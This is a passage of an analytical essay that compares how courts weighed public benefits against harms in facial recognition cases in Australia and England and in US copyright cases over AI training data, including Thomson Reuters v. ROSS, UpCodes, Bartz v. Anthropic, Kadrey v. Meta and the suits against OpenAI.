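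Kind and the Tribunal also defined the problem differently. Kind wanted to judge the system against all retail crime in the stores, including crime by first-time offenders, whom it could never recognise. The Tribunal accepted Bunnings' narrower description, repeat offending by known offenders. On that description, MacDonald's concession about the vast majority of incidents mattered much less, and it was hard to name an alternative, since no other security measure could pick out known offenders as they came in. Google won its case against Oracle by describing its aim broadly, but in both cases the winner's description fitted what the challenged act could achieve.

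The Tribunal still accepted that scanning every customer was a significant intrusion. It gave weight to the near-instant deletion and to the particular dangers of a Bunnings store, which is large, has several entrances, and sells axes, drills and screwdrivers that a customer could use as weapons. Bunnings lost on other points because it had not done a formal, documented risk assessment, its privacy policy did not mention the system, and its signs were inadequate. One said only that video surveillance "may include facial recognition". Bunnings argued that disclosing the system in its policy would help offenders, but the Tribunal replied that advance notice can deter them. If so, Bunnings' secrecy may have reduced the safety benefit it claimed.

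Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she told retailers to treat the ruling as a case study "rather than a green light".

### Kmart

Kmart Australia, a discount chain in the same group as Bunnings, used facial recognition against refund fraud, mainly by people who took goods from the shelves and asked for their money back. It started with one store in June 2020, added 27 more in the second half of 2021, and stopped in July 2022, days after the regulator opened its investigation. Kind (2025), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, found this use unlawful.

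Kmart's system took five or six images of each person at the entrance and again at the returns counter. Kmart stored the images of everyone who came in so that staff could look up a customer's arrival if a refund request seemed suspicious, for example because there was no receipt. It also kept a shared database of suspected fraudsters.

Kmart estimated how much it paid out in refunds without receipts and what share was probably fraudulent. Kind accepted that the fraud was real, but found that the system could deal with only some of the five fraud techniques Kmart had described, and did not do so reliably. The fraud that stores recorded preventing was small compared with Kmart's estimate of the total. Kmart attributed this to the pandemic, when lockdowns closed stores and customers wore masks, and argued that stores had used the system properly only in its last few months. Kind took this into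 account, but the figures for 2022 did not change her view.

She also compared the savings with Kmart's annual revenue of $9.2 billion. That comparison is weak, since a theft costs the same whether the shop is large or small. The comparison with total fraud is more useful because it measures the share of fraud the cameras prevented. The published ruling omits the amounts, so readers cannot check either comparison or work out how much fraud Kmart prevented for each person it scanned.

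Kind said Kmart could instead have put the returns counter at or before the entrance, fitted electronic tags to its goods, employed more loss-prevention staff, or required a receipt and photo identification for refunds. Kmart argued that an alternative should count only if it was as effective as facial recognition. Kind rejected that test because shops usually combine several security measures, and she asked instead whether less intrusive methods were practical and effective. Her test was stricter than that of the Cologne court, which accepted that Meta could reject alternatives that would produce an inferior assistant.

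Kmart tried to avoid the comparison by describing its "appropriate action" as checking whether a customer was on its database of suspects. Kind considered this circular, because any method is necessary if the company defines its aim as using that method. The Tribunal's description of the problem in Bunnings is less open to this objection, because repeat offending exists whether or not a shop has cameras, and Bunnings had evidence that repeat offenders caused most of its losses.

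The two cases differed in other ways too.

| | Bunnings | Kmart |
|---|---|---|
| Stores | 62 or 63 | 28 |
| People scanned | Likely hundreds of thousands | Tens or even hundreds of thousands |
| Aim | Recognise known thieves and violent customers | Detect fraudulent refunds |
| Images of people who matched nobody | Deleted within milliseconds | Stored for an undisclosed period |
| Alternatives | None that could recognise known offenders | Receipts, identification, tags, more staff, a counter at the entrance |
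| Result on the exception | Applied, on review in 2026 | Did not apply, in 2025 |

Kind ruled on Kmart before the Tribunal relaxed the standard for a reasonable belief. Kmart could now argue that its belief was also reasonably open to it, since she accepted that the manager responsible genuinely held it. Its case would still be weaker than that of Bunnings, because its main benefit was financial, it stored everyone's images for longer, and it had not properly examined obvious alternatives. Kind found no evidence of a privacy assessment before the trial, although the group's standards required Kmart to compare the benefits and risks with those of other options.

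Kmart's one safety argument was that clear evidence helped staff refuse refunds and made customers less likely to turn aggressive. Kind treated this as a convenient side effect. iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy* reports that after the ruling, Kmart's parent company, Wesfarmers, said that threatening incidents connected with refunds had risen by 85 percent between August 2024 and March 2025, and other threatening incidents by 28 percent. Kmart had switched off the cameras two years before that period. In August 2024 it began to require proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns, which was close to one of the alternatives that Kind recommended. The figures are therefore better evidence of the harm from that alternative than of the benefit of facial recognition. Kind answered that any method of refusing refunds, including facial recognition, can lead to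 confrontations.

### The South Wales Police case

The Court of Appeal directly considered the question of numbers in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Between May 2017 and April 2019 the force used live facial recognition about 50 times at large public events, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Its watchlists held between 400 and 800 people, and it immediately deleted the biometric data of everyone else. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, objected to the scanning in general and to two occasions when he said the cameras had captured him.

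In December 2017, police put a van in a busy Cardiff shopping street for eight hours. The facial recognition system produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. At a defence exhibition in March 2018, the system recognised one person, who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. Police arrested nobody. If the December deployment was of average size, the system scanned about 10,000 faces that day, or 5,000 for each arrest.

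Bridges won his appeal in August 2020 because police could interfere with private life only under clear rules, and the force's documents left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The judges did not need to decide whether the scanning did more harm than good, but they discussed proportionality anyway because they had heard full argument on it. Their remarks on it are guidance for later courts, not a binding ruling.

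The parties disputed only the final, balancing step of the proportionality test. Bridges's lawyer did not argue that a less intrusive measure would have worked, so the force never had to show what the cameras added to ordinary policing, such as officers with photographs of the people they were looking for.

The lower court had found that the police struck a fair balance. It noted that they had worked openly, for a limited time and in a limited area. It also noted that they had made two arrests, identified the person behind the bomb threat and wrongly arrested nobody. The intrusion on Bridges was almost instantaneous, and no officer saw his data.

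In the first of two criticisms, Bridges's lawyer argued that a court should consider the benefits the police expected as well as the results. The appeal judges thought this might be right in principle but that it helped the police. It does when an operation turns out worse than expected, but it helps the claimant when the operation turns out better, because an unexpected arrest could not have justified the scanning beforehand.

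Bridges also argued that the lower court had counted only the effect on him and ignored everyone else the cameras had scanned. The judges thought it may well be appropriate to count the effect on everyone a general measure touches when someone challenges that measure, such as a policy or a law. But they read this claim as a complaint about what the police had done to Bridges on particular days. In any case, they held, the effect on each other passer-by was just as negligible, and weighing these effects was "not a question of simple multiplication", because an effect with very little weight does not become heavier when others experience it too.

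### Whether small harms add up

The difficulty with this answer is that the benefit of the scanning is itself a sum of benefits to many people. The judges weighed one person's loss against the community's interest in safety, which is made up of the interests of its members.

In an invented example, a day's scanning leads to arrests worth £20,000 to a city of 300,000 people, or about 7p per resident, while each scan causes a loss of privacy equivalent to 50p for the person scanned.

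| Method | 10,000 people scanned | 100,000 people scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Add up both sides | £20,000 against £5,000: justified | £20,000 against £50,000: not justified |
| Add up benefits only | £20,000 against 50p: justified | £20,000 against 50p: justified |
| Add up neither side | 7p against 50p: not justified | 7p against 50p: not justified |

Only the first method takes into account how many people are scanned. Under the second, which is closest to the reasoning in Bridges, a police force can scan ten times as many people to make the same arrests without weakening its case. This matters in practice because South Wales Police intended to process as many faces as possible at each deployment. The third method is consistent, but it would rule out many ordinary public measures that burden each person slightly more than they benefit them.

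The judges treated the scan as an interference with Bridges's right to private life, serious enough to need clear rules, and gave it "very little weight". The first of two good replies on their behalf is that a harm can be so slight that it counts for nothing, even when multiplied by 500,000. That does not fit what they said, because they gave the scan some weight, and even a very small weight becomes larger when multiplied by that number.

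The other reply is stronger. The benefits of an arrest are spread unevenly, and somebody who would otherwise have been attacked gains a great deal. A judge could find that person's claim stronger than any one passer-by's without adding up benefits across many people. This justifies scanning for dangerous people, but it works less well for the actual watchlists. The list in the shopping street covered 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime. The list at the defence exhibition included people linked to minor offences, whose arrest may not spare anybody a serious injury.

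A court that counts rare, large benefits should also count rare, large harms. Two of the ten alerts in the shopping street were wrong. The police did not intervene over one of them, but a false match can lead to a stop, a search or an arrest, and more scanning produces more false matches. A court that considers only what happens when the software discards an innocent person's data does not weigh these cases.

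The number of people affected can also matter in a way that doesn't involve multiplying the harm to each person. One camera van for a day leaves people free to move around a city unrecognised, but cameras on every street would take away that anonymity altogether, which is worse than many single days with one van. The judges' exception for general measures leaves room for this argument, but only if a claimant challenges the whole policy.

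In Australia, Kind did give weight to the number of people affected. She relied on the effect on "the many thousands of individuals not suspected of refund fraud" and on the fact that Kmart had collected everyone's data to catch a far smaller group. She also added up the fraud prevented when she assessed the benefits. Under the FTC's 1980 letter, small injuries to many consumers can likewise be added together.

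### The Metropolitan Police case

The next major English challenge concerned a general policy, which the judges in Bridges had treated as a separate situation. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) describes it as a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on the overt use of live facial recognition in London. One claimant was Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the system had mistaken for his brother, who was on a watchlist. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* reports that police stopped him in central London and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. The other claimant was Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

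On 21 April 2026 the court dismissed the claim. According to Local Government Lawyer, the judges found that the September 2024 policy did not give officers unlawfully broad discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras. It therefore complied with the rights to private life, expression and assembly. The Metropolitan Police won on this point, where South Wales Police had lost, because its rules were clearer.

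The force called the result a "significant and important victory for public safety", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. But the judges had not been asked to measure public safety. As CMS points out, the claimants argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion, not that live facial recognition was inherently unlawful. The court also said that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of race discrimination. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

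One question is whether the gain in safety across London justifies scanning so many people who are on no watchlist. Thompson's experience would have been useful evidence on that question, because the harm to him alone was not negligible. When the ruling came out, the claimants planned to appeal, according to *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026). An appeal on the same grounds would again be about the clarity of the rules, so a court may not have to decide how much weight to give the people scanned until someone challenges the policy as disproportionate.

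## Legal headnotes and a rival search tool: Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, became the first US appeals court to decide whether training an AI system on copyrighted material is fair use. It ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters' work to build a competing product. ROSS had argued that its copying helped the public to use the law and helped AI to develop. The complaint came from a business whose rival had used its work, whereas the people who objected to Meta's training and to facial recognition complained of lost privacy, which is hard to value in money.

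### How ROSS used the headnotes

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online service that lawyers use to search court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions. Thomson Reuters adds headnotes to them, each of which briefly explains one point of law and links to the passage it comes from. Its editors try to keep a headnote to 800 characters and generally follow the court's language, but each headnote must make sense to a reader who has not seen the opinion.

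ROSS grew out of an IBM competition that three computer science students at the University of Toronto entered. Its search engine took a legal question in ordinary language and returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. The search engine wrote no text of its own, so it was not generative AI.

ROSS first had to train its software to recognise which passages answer which questions. According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the panel of three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, ROSS hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos with the help of a subcontractor. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to compose the questions because the headnotes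 were "an easy way" to frame them. The passages they labelled great were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the same headnotes. ROSS therefore benefited from the editors' judgement about which passage matched which point of law, as well as from their wording.

ROSS's expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, reviewed them and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 had been copied. On appeal, ROSS did not dispute that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that ROSS was responsible for LegalEase's actions.

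ROSS openly competed with Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw at prices "in line with" Westlaw's, its executives hoped the product would be a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. ROSS shut down its platform the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

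### The benefits ROSS claimed

ROSS's most specific claim was that its use of the headnotes had increased access to justice. Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reports that ROSS made this claim in its opening brief on appeal, which also said the use had "radically promoted scientific progress". A search engine that understands ordinary questions could help people who have never learned to search a legal database. But ROSS's advertising weakened the claim, since a service at Westlaw's prices does little for people who cannot afford Westlaw.

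ROSS also argued more broadly that "future innovation in AI depends on a finding of fair use in this instance" (quoted in Speight, 2025, *Third Circ grants first ‘fair use’ AI and copyright appeal*). That benefit would come from the ruling rather than the copying. Under Google v. Oracle, the 2021 Supreme Court decision on which such arguments rest, judges are to consider the public benefits that the copying will likely produce. ROSS had been closed for four years by the time of the appeal, so its copying was unlikely to produce any more benefits. The remaining benefit was the precedent's effect on other companies, and nearly any defendant in a new industry can make that argument.

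In March 2026 ROSS added a national security argument. In a letter to the panel, it argued that court papers the AI company Anthropic had just filed against the Defense Department, along with other recent events, confirmed that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, because the government "heavily relies on AI models" that need training data (Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026)). ROSS also pointed the judges to a Justice Department statement, which Thomson Reuters said did not support ROSS's defence (Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*).

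The national security argument had the weakest connection to the case. Even if the Pentagon depends on large language models, ROSS had built a search engine for lawyers, and a ruling about headnotes could harm the government only if later courts extended it to very different systems. The argument amounted to a request that the judges also decide the cases about those systems, in the developers' favour.

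### The trial judge's two answers

Judge Bibas normally sits on the Third Circuit and was hearing the case as a trial judge in Delaware. In 2023 he largely refused to grant summary judgment, which is a ruling without trial, because the parties disputed important facts. He thought both sides had given plausible accounts of the public benefit and that a jury should choose between them. On 11 February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled that ROSS's use was not fair. This was the first time a US court had reached a conclusion on fair use and AI training data, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

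He now rejected the access argument, accepting that the public has an interest in reading the law but saying that court opinions are freely available and the public has no right to Thomson Reuters's analysis of them. He added that copyright also benefits the public, because the chance to earn money encourages people to build useful things, such as good research tools. He also said ROSS could have written whatever it took from Thomson Reuters, or paid LegalEase to write it, without infringing.

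The point about free opinions is incomplete, because ten million opinions are of little use to a person who cannot find the right one. A better way to search them is a real benefit even if anyone may read them. The point about writing the questions independently is stronger, because it applies however good ROSS's search engine was.

Claims Journal reports that Bibas found ROSS's use was not transformative because it had copied the headnotes as a shortcut to building a rival to Westlaw. In assessing market harm, he counted harm to Westlaw itself and to a potential market for data to train legal AI systems. Thomson Reuters did not have to prove that it was selling such data. ROSS had the burden of proving fair use, and it had not shown that this market did not exist or that its copying would not harm it. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) expected this discussion of purpose and market impact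 to influence later courts.

Bibas found that the purpose of the use and its effect on the market favored Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the work and the amount copied favored ROSS. He treated market harm as the most important factor. At the parties' request, he then allowed an immediate appeal on whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether ROSS's use was fair.

### "An ordinary copyright case"

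The appeal judges agreed with the result. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains that the headnotes met the low threshold for originality because editors had to choose the legal issue, the facts to include and a concise way to describe the point.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote at the start of the opinion that, on ROSS's account, the case "appears to concern the future of AI legal technology", but that it was in fact "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Copyright disputes often involve new technology, she observed, and the court regularly applies established principles to it.

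The label alone does not settle much, because public benefits can matter in an ordinary fair use case too. They helped ROSS little because of what the court decided about purpose and need.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the court's reasoning. ROSS argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while ROSS only trained software on them and never showed them to anyone. The court accepted that this intermediate step was "arguably" a slight difference. But it found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law and ROSS used them to build a platform that does the same.

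A broad description of the purpose had helped Google against Oracle, but it hurt ROSS. Described narrowly, ROSS's purpose was to teach software to match questions with passages, which Westlaw's headnotes do not do for a reader. Because ROSS had sold its product as a replacement for Westlaw, the court preferred the broader description, legal research, which is also Westlaw's purpose.

The court also distinguished two groups of earlier cases that had favoured copying. Google had scanned whole libraries for its book search, but the search served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books. In several software cases, developers had to copy code to reach parts that copyright does not protect or to make programs work together. The court wrote that "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," and ROSS had no need to copy because it could have written its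 questions from the ten million opinions it already held.

The benefit of the copying is only what it added over writing the questions directly from opinions. Suppose for illustration that writing a question this way would have cost ROSS $20 more than adapting a headnote. Across 25,000 memos, copying would have saved ROSS $500,000, and the search engine, with any benefits to lawyers and their clients, would have existed either way. ROSS could reply that a young company might not have had the money, so the search engine would have come later or not at all. That is possible, and a court could check it against the company's accounts. But accepting this argument would give the strongest defence to the copiers with the least money.

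Of the other factors, the nature of the work slightly favoured ROSS because the headnotes were published and largely factual. ROSS said that it had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,400, ten times the number that Bibas held it had copied. Bibas had decided the factor on the amount copied for ROSS because its users never saw a headnote. The appeal court found that ROSS had taken more than it needed, since it needed none, and added that each headnote is a complete work. Market harm favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw.

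The court also said that ROSS's conduct counted against it, to the extent that good faith still matters in fair use. Brinsa describes a footnote about ROSS's attempts to get into Westlaw. ROSS used the credentials of a law firm that had invested in it, although it had learned that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a solo practitioner, and another used a student account.

### Building codes that anyone can read

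Five months earlier, the same appeals court had accepted that a company's copying benefited the public, even though the company had copied far more completely than ROSS. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises the decision. ASTM, a non-profit organisation, writes technical standards and pays for the work by selling and licensing them. Legislatures often give a standard legal force by naming it in a law without printing the text. Ten ASTM standards became binding this way through the 2018 International Building Code, which Philadelphia and other places have adopted.

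UpCodes, a for-profit startup, put those ten standards online in full. Anyone with a free account could read them, and paying customers also got tools for annotating documents and using AI. ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction, but the trial court refused. In April 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the refusal because UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair use defence.

The court found the use transformative, although UpCodes had not changed a word, because it served a different purpose. ASTM writes standards to spread good industry practice, while UpCodes published them so that people could read and obey the law. UpCodes could not "achieve its purpose of disseminating the law without copying the law itself". For the same reason, it could copy whole standards, including the non-mandatory parts, which can help readers understand the requirements. The company's profit motive mattered little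 because customers paid for the tools, not the standards.

The effect on the market was less clear. UpCodes' copies were effective substitutes for ASTM's own, but ASTM had since updated nine of the ten standards and UpCodes still showed the 2018 versions. Nobody could say whether free access to the old versions reduced sales of the new ones. The judges had "no insight" into how much of ASTM's revenue came from standards that are part of the law. They called the public benefit of making the law available "clear and significant". They also recognised a possible harm to the public, because an organisation that loses enough income may stop updating standards that keep buildings safe, but on the evidence so far they could not tell how likely that was.

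### Why access to the law counted for UpCodes but not for ROSS

Both companies sought profit, and both said that they gave the public better access to the law. The cases differed in most other respects.

| | UpCodes | ROSS |
|---|---|---|
| Material copied | Ten standards, in full | 2,243 headnotes |
| Legal force of the material | Binding as part of building codes | None; it summarises opinions that are free to read |
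| Could users see the copies? | Yes | No |
| Could the company do without copying? | No | Yes, by writing its own questions |
| Harm to the owner's sales | Unclear | Some firms had switched to ROSS |
| Stage of the case | Preliminary injunction refused | Partial summary judgment for the owner |

UpCodes met a specific need. A builder in Philadelphia has to comply with the standards and cannot do so without reading them. The claimed benefit was weak in only one way, because it went to people other than the owner who bore the loss. The benefit was present and likely, and it depended entirely on the copying. UpCodes also copied only what that need required. It published only standards that were part of the law, and it did not replace an old version until a law adopted the new one.

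ROSS also benefited lawyers while it was open, but that benefit did not depend on the headnotes. This was probably the most important difference between the two cases. If Westlaw's headnotes had been the only way to find out what the law required, the access argument would have been much stronger, even for a company that hoped to take Westlaw's customers.

Substitution is a less tidy explanation. A reader could use UpCodes' copy in place of ASTM's, whereas nobody could read a headnote on ROSS. ROSS replaced the service around the headnotes, and its own advertisements and executives supplied good evidence of that. ASTM had better evidence of direct copying than Thomson Reuters did, but worse evidence of financial harm, since it had not shown that it lost sales.

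The two courts also treated gaps in the evidence differently. In ROSS, Bibas held the lack of evidence about a market for training data against the defendant. In UpCodes, the lack of evidence about revenue left the market factor undecided, and the other three factors favoured the defendant strongly enough to decide the appeal. This is partly because the appeal judges in UpCodes asked only whether the trial court had abused its discretion, on provisional evidence. A full trial could still show that ASTM is losing money it needs. A clear benefit that depends on the copying may therefore be enough for a defendant to win despite uncertainty about harm, at least for a time.

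### How far the ruling reaches

The court's sealed opinion became public on 30 September, and both sides of the wider dispute responded within days. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says that the court did a disservice to fair use and got merger wrong. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. It matters to the question of benefit because, if a headnote is close to the only concise way to state a point of law, whoever owns the headnote comes close to controlling how the point can be stated. ROSS's copying would then look more like UpCodes'. But Bibas had kept only the headnotes whose wording differed clearly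 from the opinion, which suggests that they could have been written in other ways.

Generative AI companies had hoped to use UpCodes in their own defence. *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* (Robertson, 2026) reported in April that the decision might show them a way to win but would be hard to apply to AI. UpCodes did not win ROSS its case, but a developer of language models could argue that the ROSS ruling does not apply to it, since its product does much more than compete with the works it learned from. Even so, *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no 'ordinary copyright case'* (World IP Review, 2026) predicts that plaintiffs and judges will reuse the court's way of framing fair use.

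The distinction between needing to copy and finding it easier is the part of the decision most likely to carry over to other AI cases. ROSS could have had people write 25,000 questions. A developer that trains on millions of books cannot commission replacements for them, but it may be able to buy licences, use works that are out of copyright, or train on less. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that ROSS has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question".

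## Books and news articles as training data: Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

ROSS lost partly because it could have written its own training questions. Developers of large language models have a better claim to need other people's text, because their models learn from billions of pages, more than anyone could commission. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco considered that claim in authors' lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta. Both found that training a model on books was fair use on the evidence before them, but they disagreed about the harm to authors. A judge in New York must now decide the same question in a much larger case against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft. The US government has asked him to decide it in the companies' favour.

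### Bartz v. Anthropic

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites and kept them in a permanent library for its staff to use. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It trained its models on selections from both collections.

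On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on the training, the scanning and the pirated library as separate uses. He found the training transformative, "spectacularly so", because Anthropic had copied the books to build a system that writes new text, not to distribute them. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever shown a user a copy of their work. He also found the scanning fair, since each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought.

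The authors argued that Claude would help people produce competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. He held that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Alsup ruled against Anthropic over its library of pirated books. Anthropic argued that the eventual use in training justified the downloads. Alsup answered that the company could have bought the books, as it later did, and that it had kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them. He doubted that any defendant could show that it needed to download pirated copies of works it could have bought.

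Alsup considered the technology very beneficial, but he let those benefits excuse only the copying they required. Training on a book requires a copy of it, but the copy does not have to be stolen. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly when it told ROSS that ease does not justify copying.

### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria decided a case over Meta's Llama models, brought by thirteen authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the essayist Ta-Nehisi Coates. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative. Meta's expert had tried hard to make Llama reproduce the authors' books and never got more than about 50 words from any of them.

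Unlike Alsup, Chhabria considered Meta's pirated downloads part of the training, since Meta had made them for that purpose. He also saw no evidence that they had helped the pirate sites.

He also thought Alsup had brushed aside the harm to authors. In his view, teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He called this harm market dilution, meaning that AI output can harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if those works don't copy theirs.

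In an invented example, readers buy 1,000 gardening guides a year, spread evenly over 50 titles, so each sells 20 copies. Someone uses a language model to publish 450 more guides that shoppers find just as good. If total sales stay the same, each title now sells two copies. The human authors have lost 90 percent of their sales, even though none of the new guides contains a sentence from an old one.

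Chhabria expected market dilution to harm some authors more than others. He thought readers who want Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would still buy it, but lesser-known biographers and writers of typical romance or spy novels might lose their market. He expected dilution to defeat the fair use defence in most cases, and said that developers would generally have to pay for the books they train on.

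Meta won anyway, because the authors had barely mentioned dilution and offered no evidence of it. Meta had submitted an economist's analysis that found no effect of Llama on their sales. The authors argued mainly that Llama could reproduce their books, which the tests contradicted, and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected the licence-fee claim as circular, because any copier who wins on fair use has avoided paying a fee. He wrote that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments", and limited his ruling to the thirteen authors who sued.

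The wording of the fourth fair use factor gives the theory some support, because it does not require market harm to come from similar works. But copyright protects an author's expression, not the author's market share, and Chhabria acknowledged that indirect dilution had never made a difference in a case before.

This harm will also be hard to prove, because the plaintiff's loss has to come from the copying. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could write the 450 guides equally well, the human authors would lose the same sales. Comparing the two models can therefore reduce the harm attributed to the copying as well as the benefit.

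### Whether developers could pay

Meta argued that the public interest would suffer badly if developers could not train on copyrighted text without paying. Chhabria called the suggestion that rulings against developers would stop the technology "ridiculous". He wrote that the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from these products, so if they needed the books as much as they said, they would find a way to pay the owners. They could also train on works that are out of copyright.

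Chhabria counted as the benefit at stake only what the public would lose if Meta had to buy licences, not everything that Llama can do. This reasoning is persuasive when a large company objects to the price, but less so when nobody can find the owners. Meta had looked into licensing and given up, partly because publishers often did not hold the necessary rights. Chhabria expected a market to develop once developers had no free alternative, but he had no evidence of how long that would take or which books it would leave out. A university that wants to train a model for research may also lack Meta's money.

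Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to that market. Under his approach, a developer has to buy an ordinary copy of each book and may then train on it without paying for a licence. At an assumed $20 a copy, seven million books would have cost Anthropic $140 million.

### The settlement with Anthropic

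Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. In July 2025 he allowed the three authors to represent other copyright owners in a class action. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, for permission to appeal that decision. *Anthropic supported by amici briefs in 9th Circuit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) lists the groups that backed the request, including library associations, technology trade bodies and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

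Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. Under the Copyright Act, a court can award between $750 and $150,000 per work, with the higher amounts reserved for deliberate infringement. Anthropic therefore risked between $360 million and $72 billion at trial.

The settlement sum is a poor guide to what a licence to train would cost, because Anthropic was paying for its use of pirate sites. The settlement also ended the case before the Ninth Circuit could consider Alsup's view of training. No appeals court had reviewed Alsup's or Chhabria's reasoning on fair use when the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS in September 2026.

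### The Copyright Office report

The U.S. Copyright Office had taken dilution seriously before Chhabria did, in a "pre-publication" report on generative AI training released on 9 May 2025, six weeks before his ruling. The Office concluded that training for research or analysis was likely to be fair use if it did not put the works back on the market. It considered commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing content unlikely to qualify, especially if the works were accessed illegally.

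The Copyright Office admitted that it was in uncharted territory on market dilution, but it read the fourth fair use factor as covering harm from AI-generated works of the same kind as the originals, because AI systems can produce them so quickly and in such numbers. It saw strong claims to public benefit on both sides, since people gain from AI tools and also from new books, music and journalism. It thought licensing, where feasible, could preserve both benefits.

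The report does not bind any court. The administration removed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, shortly after the report's release, and she is contesting her removal. Sixteen months later, the Justice Department attacked the Office's view of dilution and told the court not to defer to it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*.

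### The case against OpenAI and Microsoft

The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. Other news plaintiffs include the publishers of the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept.

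On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment. The news plaintiffs are suing over 10.8 million articles, but their experts found only 6.3 million in the training data, according to OpenAI's figures in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The publishers want damages for each article instead of each newspaper issue. If Stein agreed and found that all 6.3 million articles were infringed, the legal minimum of $750 per article would total about $4.7 billion.

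OpenAI centred its defence on the public benefit. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the technology puts "the world's facts within reach of anyone who asks", and that more than a billion people use it. The company's web page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* adds benefits to medical research, small businesses and local newsrooms, and accuses the newspaper of obstructing them for its own gain.

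Most of those benefits come from AI in general, and the brief gives little evidence of what the plaintiffs' articles added. Several of its examples are recent facts, such as the level of the Dow on 5 August 2026. ChatGPT gets these from Browse, which fetches web pages when a user asks a question, not from training. Another example is the Giants' 1951 pennant win, which a model could learn from many sources besides these publishers. OpenAI also told the court that it had collected a broad range of text and had not targeted news.

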